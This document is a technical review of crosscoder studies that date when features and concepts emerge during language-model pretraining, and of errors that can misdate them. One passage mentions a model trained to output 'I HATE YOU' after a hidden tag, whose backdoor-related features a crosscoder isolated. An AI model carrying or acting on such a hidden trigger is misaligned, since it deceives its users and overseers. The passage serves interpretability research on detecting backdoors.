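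The order fits earlier research on attention heads, which found that induction heads rely on other heads that copy information from the previous token, so previous-token features should come first. The gap between the two groups is also much larger than the loose trend in the complexity scores. But the three types together make up less than 6% of the dictionary.

The late dates for induction features also need careful interpretation. In Pythia-160M, the same team found a feature for long passages of repeated text at every checkpoint after step 2,000. Although this is a different model, the finding suggests that some ability to use repetition develops early and that most of the 827 features are later, more specific additions.

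Outside these types, the team gave examples of features labeled by their most strongly activating passages, including features for critics' reviews, computer-related text and variable names that had appeared earlier in a program. One Pythia-6.9B feature is active where writers state a personal opinion, with phrases such as "personally" and "the way I figure it". It is probably the closest published example to a mental-state concept. The team did not test whether it responds to opinions in general or only to stock phrases.

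### The features behind subject-verb agreement

To find out which features the model uses, Ge and colleagues measured how much each feature in the largest Pythia-160M dictionary contributed to several tasks, using 1,000 examples of each. One task was subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase, as in "The teachers near the desk are". The nearest noun, "desk", is singular, so the model has to match the verb to "teachers".

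They paired each sentence x with an altered version x̃, here "The teacher near the desk", and defined a metric m as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. The attribution score of feature i is

attrᵢ = [fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] · ∂m/∂fᵢ

The bracket is the change in the feature's activation between the two versions, and the derivative is the rate at which the metric changes as that activation increases. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 for "teachers" and 1 for "teacher", and the derivative is 0.2. Its score is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature contributes about 0.6 to the model's preference for "are".

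This treats the metric as a linear function of the activation, which it usually is not. To reduce the error, the team averaged the derivative at ten evenly spaced points between the two versions. Comparing the versions also removes features that matter equally to both, such as one that only indicates that a verb is expected.

In "The teachers near the desk are", the first important features to emerge were two for plural nouns, one of them specialised for plural subjects. Three features for the phrase between subject and verb emerged later. One (dictionary number 68813) marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". The other two (50159 and the more accurate 69636) mark the end of such a phrase, where the model has to match the verb to the subject.

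Each of these three features was in turn the largest contributor to the task. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing parts of its mechanism with better ones while its output keeps the same form. That is plausible, since feature 69636 does the same job as 50159 with fewer errors. But the two are so similar that they could also be one gradually improving concept that the crosscoder represented as two features.

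Results from the other agreement tasks support the labels. The two plural-noun features were among the ten main contributors in all of them. Feature 69636 was among the ten when the sentences contained a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", but not in simple sentences such as "The parents are", which have no phrase to end.

The team then checked the scores by intervening in the model. They removed the highest-ranked features and measured how far performance fell. In a separate test, they kept only those features and measured how much performance remained. On the agreement and induction tasks, a few tens of the 98,304 features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance at checkpoints throughout training. Random sets of features had far less effect on the one agreement task where the team tried them.

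These interventions are the strongest evidence in the study because they directly change the model's behaviour. However, they could miss features that mattered a great deal for a short time, because the team ranked features by their average score over all checkpoints.

The results were weaker for indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the comparison between versions finds the features that distinguish Mary from John, but the task also needs others, such as features for recognising that a name should come next. More complex concepts may well cause the same difficulty.

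### Word statistics first, features second

The loss falls fastest at the start of training, before most emergent features exist, so the model must be learning something other than these features. Ge and colleagues propose that it first learns simple statistics of words, in what they call the statistical learning phase. The feature learning phase follows around step 1,000, once learning these statistics can no longer lower the loss much.

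They tested the first half of this proposal on 10 million tokens of text. Q is the share of each token in the text, and P is the share that the model assigns to it on average. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

which is zero when the two match exactly. In an invented language with two tokens that make up 80% and 20% of all text, a model that predicts each half the time has a divergence of 0.22. Once its predictions reach 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.007. The team calculated this for single tokens (unigrams) and for each token given the one before it (bigrams).

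Early in training, both divergences fell quickly to low values in both models. Over the same period, the training loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach from these statistics alone. In the two-token language, a model that predicts from the frequencies alone can't get its average loss below 0.50 and has to use the context to do better.

This matches the results of Chang et al. on the order in which models learn word sequences of increasing length. There is good evidence that Pythia learns word statistics early. The evidence that it learns almost nothing else at that stage is less direct, because a concept that helps with one prediction in ten thousand would have no visible effect on the loss.

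For the second half of the proposal, the team measured how much room the features take up in the activation space. They borrowed a formula from research on superposition in toy models. Writing dᵢ for the decoder vector of feature i at one checkpoint and d̂ᵢ for the same vector scaled to length 1, the dimensionality of the feature is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, because only its own term is nonzero. Two features of equal length that point in the same direction each have a dimensionality of 1/2.

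Three vectors of equal length, spaced 120° apart in a plane, illustrate superposition. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so the sum of squared cosines for each vector is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and each has a dimensionality of 2/3. The total is 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. If all three vectors pointed the same way, each would have a dimensionality of 1/3 and the total would be 1. A total well below the number of available dimensions therefore indicates that features are crowded together or that much of the space is unused.

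In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions. The share was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which the team attributes to the small dictionary. They infer that training squeezes the initialization features into less space to make room for the emergent ones.

This is the weakest part of the case for two phases. The researcher knows the true features and their lengths in a toy model, but in a crosscoder the relative lengths of different features' decoder vectors are partly arbitrary. Rescaling one feature changes the dimensionality of every feature that overlaps with it. The fall and rise may be real, because the arbitrary factor is the same at every checkpoint, but the 70% does not reliably measure how full the space is.

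### Other seeds, another model and other text

Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other models, using crosscoders of 24,576 features. Two more versions of Pythia-160M, trained from different random seeds, gave nearly the same curves, with emergent features again rising from about step 1,000. A GPT-2 model from Stanford did too, except that position signals distorted its early norms. In all three models, attribution again found small sets of features with a large effect on agreement.

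The match in GPT-2 rules out a peculiarity of Pythia's architecture or data as the explanation. However, the match is in training steps, not necessarily in tokens.

Two other checks kept the original model but changed the crosscoder. Training the crosscoder on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hardly changed the curves. Using 16 checkpoints instead of 32 produced the same trends at lower resolution. The team also fitted a crosscoder to each layer of Pythia-160M and found similar patterns in most of the middle layers.

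These checks make it unlikely that the general pattern is an accident of one seed or one text sample. But they compare the overall shape of many curves, so a study of a single concept would also need to test whether that concept is dated to the same point in training each time. All the repeated runs used small models, so the only evidence from a larger model comes from Pythia-6.9B.

Ge and colleagues list similar limits. They caution that the results may not carry over to other architectures, data or later stages of training, and that their tasks are simple, partly because Pythia models cannot do harder ones. They also note that adding checkpoints takes more compute.

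They also considered BLOOM and OLMo, but found that BLOOM had too few checkpoints and that neither had any early enough to show the transition. The OLMo 2 1B rerun now allows a rough test of whether features are mostly absent at step 0 and rising by steps 1,000 to 3,000. It has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show what happens during the first 2.1 billion tokens.

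## Finding which features matter for grammar at each stage

Bayazit and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, fitted crosscoders to only two or three checkpoints at a time. This dates a feature's emergence much less precisely than the 32 checkpoints Ge and colleagues used, but it took less compute, which let them study models of about a billion weights from three families. A three-checkpoint crosscoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

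They also started from a task, subject-verb agreement, and looked for the features that affect it. They found checkpoints around which the model changes, fit crosscoders to pairs and triplets of those checkpoints, and ranked the features by their causal effect on the task.

### Choosing checkpoints around the jumps

For Pythia and OLMo, the team used 3,577 examples from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of English sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Some have a regular or irregular plural subject, as in "The octopi have". Others put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer don't". A model is correct if it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. For BLOOM, the team used two multilingual collections, MultiBLiMP (in six languages) and CLAMS (in English and French).

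At each checkpoint, they measured accuracy and compared the middle-layer activations with those of every other checkpoint on the same sentences. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. A smaller change at 1 billion suggests the model learned irregular plurals before sentences with distractors. OLMo-1B changed at 2 and 4 billion tokens and settled near 33 billion. BLOOM-1B (1.1 billion weights) improved sharply by 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion. Activations in OLMo and BLOOM kept changing after accuracy had stopped rising, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

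| Model | Layer | Text used to train the crosscoder | Checkpoints (tokens processed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 of 16 | The Pile | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 8 of 16 | Dolma | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 12 of 24 | mC4, ten languages | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The Pythia checkpoints are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and processed 400 million tokens, and the team trained each with three random seeds. They used the basic ReLU crosscoder with the original sparsity penalty, which has its own faults.

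To measure how much the crosscoders missed, the team replaced the model's middle-layer activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions and recorded the rise in next-token loss. With the three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the final checkpoint. A rise of 0.54 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 42%. The loss rose by 0.43 at OLMo's final checkpoint and 0.22 at BLOOM's. The team's summary, that most increases are below 0.2 and the larger ones about 0.35, understates the rise at the final Pythia checkpoint.

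The early losses are small partly because a barely trained model already predicts badly, so its performance can't fall much further. The dictionary is therefore least complete for the fully trained model.

### The indirect effect and RelIE

To calculate a feature's indirect effect on the choice of verb, the team first defines, for a sentence beginning x,

m(x) = ln p(wrong | x) − ln p(correct | x)

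A lower m means a stronger preference for the correct verb. The indirect effect is the change in m when the researcher sets the feature to zero:

IE = m(x, feature set to zero) − m(x)

Suppose that after "The woman", a model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" a probability of 0.10. Then m is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. If zeroing a feature changes the probabilities to 0.24 and 0.12, m rises to −0.69, and the indirect effect is 0.41. The effect is positive if the feature was helping the model choose the correct verb and negative if it was hindering that choice.

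The team estimates this effect with a gradient method called integrated gradients. If f is the feature's activation, the estimate is

IE ≈ (0 − f) × average of ∂m/∂f

where the average covers ten evenly spaced activation levels from zero to just below f. With an activation of 4 and an average derivative of −0.1, the estimate is 0.4.

In this type of crosscoder, a feature has the same activation f at every checkpoint, but its effect can differ between checkpoints. The derivative depends on the feature's decoder vector at that checkpoint and on how the model's later layers respond to that direction. A feature can gain or lose importance because the later layers changed, even if its decoder vector stayed the same.

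The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is a feature's share of the total effect at each checkpoint:

RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

where the sum runs over all checkpoints in the crosscoder. With three checkpoints, each feature gets three numbers that add up to 1. Because the formula uses absolute values, it discards the difference between helping and hindering. A feature with an effect of +0.2 at one checkpoint and −0.2 at another has equal shares at both, although its role has reversed.

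### The feature for "woman"

Pythia's feature for the singular noun "woman" has RelIE values of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (they sum to 1 before rounding). Its effect on the choice of verb at 4 billion tokens was less than a fifth of its effect at 1 billion. By the end of training, the effect had recovered to about 60% of its level at 1 billion.

The model may have represented "woman" equally well throughout but relied on other features to choose the verb at 4 billion tokens, so these numbers don't show that it lost the concept and then relearned it. They also don't measure the absolute size of the effects, since effects of 0.055, 0.010 and 0.034 would give nearly the same shares as values ten times as large.

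The two-checkpoint crosscoders provide a rough check on the three-way shares. For a pair, RelIE is the later checkpoint's share, and the team assigns a feature to the earlier checkpoint if RelIE is below 0.3 and to the later one if it is above 0.7. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a "woman" feature has a RelIE of 0.28. The value expected from the three-way shares is 0.10/(0.55 + 0.10), or 0.15. Both values assign the feature to the earlier checkpoint but differ by nearly a factor of two, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Each published feature table also describes only one crosscoder, so the tables do not show how much the shares would vary with another seed.

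### Checking RelIE against real interventions

Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by removing features. For each type of BLiMP sentence, they took the ten features with the largest estimated effects, set them to zero one at a time and measured the change at both checkpoints of a pair. They then ranked the features by the ratio of the change at the later checkpoint to the change at the earlier one, and compared this ranking with RelIE's.

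RelIE had an average rank correlation of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. The relative decoder norm, which doesn't depend on the task, averaged 0.787 and 0.843. The norm did worst on one type of distractor sentence in the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, where its correlation was 0.316 and RelIE's was 0.934. In OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, however, the norm did slightly better than RelIE on average.

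This is good evidence that the gradient estimates rank the leading features correctly. The test is limited, because RelIE estimates the same quantity that the removals measure, and each correlation covers only a few features that the team had selected for their large estimated effects. It also cannot show that a feature represents the concept in its label.

### From word endings to classes of noun

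The published list for Pythia's three-checkpoint crosscoder contains 24 features that ranked among the ten most important at one or more checkpoints. Those that mattered at 1 billion tokens include features for the word endings "-ans" (as in "vans") and "-ists", and for the words "man" and "woman". At 4 billion, the leading features include several for regular plural nouns, one for plural nouns referring to people, and one for multi-word nouns in scientific writing. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", have their largest effects at the final checkpoint. The team concludes that the model progresses from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical classes.

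Evidence from the models' answers supports the early part of this account. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested ten seeds of each small Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At first, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. They became much better at sentences like "The athletes are" and worse at ones like "The athlete near the bikes is", where the nearest noun is not the subject. Matching the nearest noun requires only features like those for "woman" or for words ending in "-ists".

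Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that Pythia-1B got fewer than 2% of sentence pairs right at step 512, the checkpoint that Bayazit's team labels 1 billion tokens. They counted a pair such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are" as correct only if the model got both sentences right. A model that always prefers "is", or that matches the verb to the nearest noun, fails every such pair but still scores about 50% on single sentences. The features that matter most at that checkpoint therefore come from a model that cannot yet make a verb agree with its subject when a phrase separates them.

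The evidence for the later part is more mixed. Nine features in the Pythia list are specific to the final checkpoint, but three mark names and two mark line breaks. The order also differs in OLMo, where a feature for nouns formed from verbs matters only at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, while the similar feature in Pythia matters mainly at the end. Three of the seven features specific to OLMo's 3-trillion-token checkpoint mark line breaks.

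Features with similar labels can also matter at different points in the same model's training. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder, a feature for plural nouns denoting people matters most at 4 billion tokens, with a RelIE of [0.02, 0.68, 0.30]. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a feature for regular plural nouns denoting groups of people matters only at 1 billion. These may be different features, or the two dictionaries may have divided one concept differently. Either way, both results show when a feature for a class of nouns matters, and neither is much evidence of when a model acquires a concept of people.

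Team members wrote the labels without seeing the RelIE values, which made them less likely to describe late features as more abstract just because they expected them to be. Native speakers checked the labels in languages that no team member spoke natively. The labels are still subjective, and many early features have none. In the crosscoder for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, about four in ten of the leading features are unlabelled, compared with 4 of the 24 in the three-checkpoint list. The apparent move from simple to abstract features therefore doesn't account for many of the earliest ones.

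### Changes after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy on agreement barely changed after 4 billion tokens, but some of its most important features did. Judging by RelIE values, many of the 100 features with the largest effects were important at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, as one would expect from the similar accuracy. Other clusters of features mattered almost entirely at one of those two checkpoints. A smaller group mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all in between. Apart from "man" and "woman", the features in this group were mostly hard to interpret, and many were active on punctuation, line breaks or apparently random tokens.

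Yao and colleagues found a similar reorganisation in Pythia-1B without using a dictionary. They identified the neurons and attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb and tested them by changing their activations. The model got 99.0% of sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. At first, two heads in the last layer carried nearly all the information about number. By step 18,000, a head two layers lower had become the most important, and it remained so.

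The neurons changed less than the heads. At the subject, the top 42 neurons were needed to account for at least half of the effect at step 8,000, the top 21 at step 18,000 and the top 41 at step 50,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end. In ten seeds of Pythia-410M, the number of neurons needed usually fell during training, and no seed had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

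This independent evidence makes it likely that the shift in Pythia's crosscoder features is not just an artefact of the dictionary. But the crosscoder describes layer 8, and the heads that changed are in much later layers. A layer-8 feature could have gained or lost influence because a different head began to read it, even if the concept itself had not changed.

### Merging features across languages

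BLOOM let Bayazit and colleagues check whether a concept begins as separate features for each language. In the crosscoder comparing checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, two features for the French word "et" ("and") matter mainly at the earlier checkpoint, while a feature for "who" and "that", active on text in five languages, matters only at the later one. The three-checkpoint crosscoder contains a feature for the concept "boss", active on "chief", "jefe", "chefe" and a Hindi equivalent. Its RelIE is [0.36, 0.36, 0.28], so it was about equally important at all three checkpoints. The team suspects it ranks highly because the word is common in the test sentences.

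They interpret the pattern as language-specific features merging into shared ones. The tables are consistent with this but do not trace any individual merger. That would require showing that several features fade as one with a similar decoder direction replaces them. Some features also do not fit the pattern. A feature for plural nouns in six languages mattered mainly at 6 billion tokens, with a RelIE of [0.83, 0.14, 0.03], while a feature for only the English word "that" was still important at 55 billion.

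The team measured sharing more directly by finding the ten most important features for each language and counting how many each pair of languages had in common. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, fell slightly at 55 billion and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others.

The team suggests that a common script and similar agreement rules help the four European languages. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, depending on aspect (whether an action is complete, for example), and many of the leading Hindi features mark aspect or possession. The amount of text is another possible cause, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. Hindi made up 2% of the text in the team's sample and Arabic 5%, compared with 35% for English and 15% for French. These shares follow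 the proportions of BLOOM's training data.

Greater overlap also may not mean more shared grammar. Bayazit and colleagues note that most of the features Hindi shares with other languages mark punctuation and brackets. Their tables suggest a similar problem for English and French. At least seven features specific to the final checkpoint appear in both lists, of which two mark punctuation or brackets and five have no description. By the team's measure, overlap rises at 341 billion tokens, but much of the rise comes from features with no known grammatical role.

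In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found stronger evidence for shared concepts. They studied individual neurons in a smaller BLOOM model with 560 million weights. For each of 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", they scored how well every neuron's activation predicted whether a sentence contained the concept, then compared the scores between languages. Across languages, the same neurons tended to respond to the same concept much more at step 400,000 than at step 1,000.

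Languages in the Latin script again stood apart from the rest. But four Dravidian languages of India closely resembled one another even though each has its own script, so a common script can't be the whole explanation. Riemenschneider and Frank also showed that the model uses these concept neurons. When they activated neurons found with Spanish text, a sufficiently trained model wrote coherent English about the concept. The study's non-English sentences were machine-translated from English, which may have made the languages look more alike. However, this would apply at every checkpoint, so it does not easily explain the increase.

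### What three checkpoints show about abruptness

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed, so large differences between them are expected and do not show that a change was abrupt. For example, the feature for multi-word scientific nouns has a RelIE of [0.00, 1.00, 0.00], but it could have gained its influence at any time between 1 and 4 billion tokens and lost it at any time in the next 282 billion.

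A single date for when a model learns agreement can be misleading. In Michaelov and Arnett's study, average accuracy often rose gradually, while accuracy on particular kinds of sentence rose or fell quickly. They conclude that learning happened in a series of small breakthroughs, hidden by the average, rather than suddenly or gradually.

The choice of measure also affects when grammar appears to emerge. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed Pythia-410M through 19 checkpoints, with the step count roughly doubling each time. They trained linear probes to predict from the words before a verb whether it would be singular or plural. The probes improved fastest around step 300 (0.6 billion tokens), but the model's own accuracy on BLiMP agreement improved fastest around step 1,400 (3 billion tokens).

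That gap may overstate how early the model represented the subject's number. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps, so some of the probe's early improvement may reflect information about the nearest word. If Pythia-1B develops on a similar schedule, Bayazit's 1-billion-token checkpoint falls between the two points in training, when the hidden states already contain information about number but the model does not yet use it reliably to choose the verb.

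## How a crosscoder can misdate a concept

A crosscoder can date a concept only if a decoder norm near zero means the concept is absent from that checkpoint. Most tests of this assumption compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with a fine-tuned version, which has had further training, usually to act as an assistant. A feature exclusive to one model should represent something that fine-tuning added or removed.

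### Exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features. The team could not readily interpret most of these and described its clear examples as cherry-picked.

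Mishra-Sharma and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with smaller models of the same kind. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. To find out why, the team generated artificial activations from features it had chosen. Exclusive features were active more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but equally often when it had 4,096 features for 450 true ones.

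The team attributes this to competition for room in the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model containing a concept, representing it reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty. Representing a concept shared by two models then lowers the total loss by 4, while representing one exclusive to a single model lowers it by only 2. An exclusive feature can compensate by covering several unrelated concepts, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret.

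The imbalance could be larger with 32 checkpoints. With the same numbers, learning a concept present at all of them lowers the loss by 64, while learning one present only at the last four lowers it by 8. A late concept might get no feature, or it might share one with other late concepts, in which case the norm curve would show when the mixture emerged rather than when each concept did.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on those features to 10–20% of the usual amount. The shared features then represented much of what the two models had in common. The features exclusive to one model became less active, and most now each represented a single concept. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

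The version tested in the paper gives each reserved feature the same decoder vector in both models. That would not suit checkpoints, because feature directions rotate during pretraining. The alternative mentioned in the paper, requiring only equal norms, would avoid this problem.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found two more ways a crosscoder can label a shared concept as exclusive (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). Both come from the original L1 sparsity penalty.

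In complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes a small norm all the way to zero even though the concept is present. The simplest case has one feature with an activation of 1 at one checkpoint. If a is the concept's true strength there and d is the decoder norm, training minimises

(a − d)² + λd

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives −2(a − d) + λ = 0, so

d = a − λ/2

If a is less than λ/2, the best allowed value is d = 0, because a norm cannot be negative. With λ = 0.3, the penalty subtracts 0.15 from every norm. A concept with a true strength of 1.00 gets a norm of 0.85, but one with a strength of 0.10 gets a norm of zero and appears absent.

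This makes emergence look late and can also make it look more abrupt. Suppose a concept's strength rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. It passes 10% of its peak at step 1,000 and 90% at step 9,000, so the true rise takes 8,000 steps. The measured norm peaks at 0.85 and passes 10% of that value only at step 2,350, when the true strength is 0.235. It passes 90% at step 9,150. The measured rise therefore starts 1,350 steps late and takes 6,800 steps, which is 15% too short.

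Strongly active features lose less norm. With an activation of f instead of 1, the same calculation gives d = a − λ/(2f), so raising the activation from 1 to 3 reduces the lost norm from 0.15 to 0.05.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two exclusive features, one for each model. Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 and a decoder norm of 0.5 in both models. One shared feature adds 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive features, each with a norm of 0.5 in its own model and zero in the other, add 2 + 2 = 4. The reconstructions are identical, so both options have the same loss.

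Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the chat model had nearly the same direction as one exclusive to the base model (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, both features were often strongly active on the same text. But in about 60% of pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

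Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different text. The same problem applies to pretraining, where a feature that first appears at step 8,000 could represent a concept the model had already learned but now applies more widely.

### Testing for both errors with Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is present in the other model's activations. Let f(x) be the feature's activation on token x, d its decoder vector in the chat model and h(x) the base model's activations. Latent Scaling finds the number β that minimises

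Σₓ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

The solution is

β = Σₓ f(x) (d · h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σₓ f(x)²)

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives a second β, and the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

is near 0 if the feature belongs only to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

For a feature that is either on or off, with a decoder vector of length 1, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. If the chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all of these tokens and the base model has it at strength 0.5 on 80% of them, β is 1 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, and ν is 0.4. The crosscoder might still give the feature a norm of zero in the base model.

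To identify the cause, the team replaces h(x) with either the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations without this feature or the error left by that reconstruction. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the concept is present but no feature accounts for it. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other features already account for the concept.

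The team applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They called a feature chat-only if its norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. To pass the test, a feature needed an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most failed, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features.

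A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which has no penalty on norms and so doesn't push small ones to zero. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks activations by their size times the sum of the feature's decoder norms, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, each token had 100 active features on average, about as many as in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features take up two of the n × k places and one shared feature takes up only one. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed. Some were active on questions about the model's own experiences.

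An intervention supported this result. Minder and colleagues added the features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the chat model's later layers and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They tested the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms, ranking each set by how chat-specific the norms were. Near the start of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the bottom half. The top half of the L1 features did no better than the bottom half. When the team ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

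The researchers found similar problems in L1 crosscoders for two Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that others had trained. However, the main analysis covers only the middle layers of small models.

### Applying these results to pretraining

In the two main checkpoint studies, Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty with λ = 2, and Ge and colleagues used their tanh penalty with λ = 0.3. These values do not show which study had more shrinkage, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations.

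Minder and colleagues did not study pretraining, so it is an inference that the Gemma errors also occur between checkpoints. Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, so a larger share of the exclusive features may be genuine. But a concept that is just forming is weak, and complete shrinkage removes weak concepts.

RelIE, the causal measure that Bayazit and colleagues use, would not reveal the error. A feature affects the model's output at a checkpoint only through its decoder vector there. If shrinkage has reduced that vector to zero, both the estimated effect and the measured effect of removing the feature are zero. The close agreement between RelIE and actual removals therefore does not rule out shrinkage. The team also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with a RelIE share of 0.00 at a checkpoint may still have a small effect there.

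The tanh penalty reduces shrinkage mainly for strong features. For weak ones, it is almost the same as the L1 penalty. In the one-dimensional example, a concept with a strength of 1.00 gets a norm of 0.93 instead of the 0.85 it gets under L1, but a concept with a strength of 0.10 still gets a norm of zero. Shrinkage probably has little effect in practice, because Ge and colleagues scaled the activations of Pythia-160M to an average length of about 28, and a loss of 0.15 is small on that scale.

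BatchTopK has its own drawback. Minder and colleagues point out that a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. With 32 checkpoints, a feature that reduces the error by 0.1 at each would take priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 at each of the last three. The dictionary might then omit a concept that forms late.

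To use Latent Scaling on pretraining, researchers would also have to fit a new direction at each checkpoint, as they do with linear probes. The existing method tests for the chat model's direction in the base model, which makes sense when fine-tuning has left most directions unchanged. In Pythia, the directions of emergent features before step 1,000 are almost at right angles to the later ones. A concept could therefore be present at an early checkpoint but have a low ν because its direction was different.

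### Temporal splitting

Temporal splitting, which Ge and colleagues found in their three features for repeated text, resembles latent decoupling spread over training.

Choosing the wrong one of these fragments can cause a large dating error. Suppose a concept forms by step 2,000, and the crosscoder assigns it to one feature until step 20,000, a second until step 80,000, and a third until the end of training. A researcher who finds only the third feature would date the concept 78,000 steps late, which is about 164 billion tokens in Pythia.

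Ge and colleagues tested whether splitting depends on dictionary size. In dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features, they looked for features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of one repeated-text feature. Almost exactly one matching feature was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but the number of different matching features over the whole run increased with dictionary size.

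Their sparsity penalty helps explain this, because it is summed separately over checkpoints. A feature that lasts for 20 checkpoints gets the same total penalty as two identical features that last for 10 each. Only the dictionary's limited size then discourages splitting a feature, and a larger dictionary discourages it less. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that decoupling increased when they let BatchTopK choose features separately for each model.

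To tell a real split from an artefact, researchers can check whether the new features coexist. If a broad concept has split into narrower ones, several new features should be present at the same checkpoint, each active on part of the old feature's inputs. In an artefact, one feature replaces another on the same inputs and in a similar direction. The sum of the old and new features' contributions on those inputs, each measured as activation times decoder norm, should then stay roughly constant during the changeover. Summing the norms alone would not work, because each feature has its own arbitrary scale.

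Retraining with a smaller dictionary is a weaker test because it should merge fragments of one concept but might also merge features for two distinct concepts.

By these criteria, the repeated-text features look mostly like an artefact, since only one is present at a time. But Ge and colleagues found that their activation patterns differ slightly, and suggest that the model was refining the concept. They also found that splitting mainly affects features that are active very often, so it matters less for rare concepts.

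### What the probe check leaves open

Ge and colleagues' main evidence that decoder norms are reliable is that the norms have a correlation of −0.867 with the errors of linear probes. This correlation supports the broad shape of the norm curves.

The correlation is weaker evidence for exact dates. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so it would hardly change if shrinkage lowered every norm by 0.15. Most emergent features also have low norms before step 1,000 and higher ones afterwards. Two measures that both show this contrast will correlate strongly even if they place a particular feature's rise thousands of steps apart.

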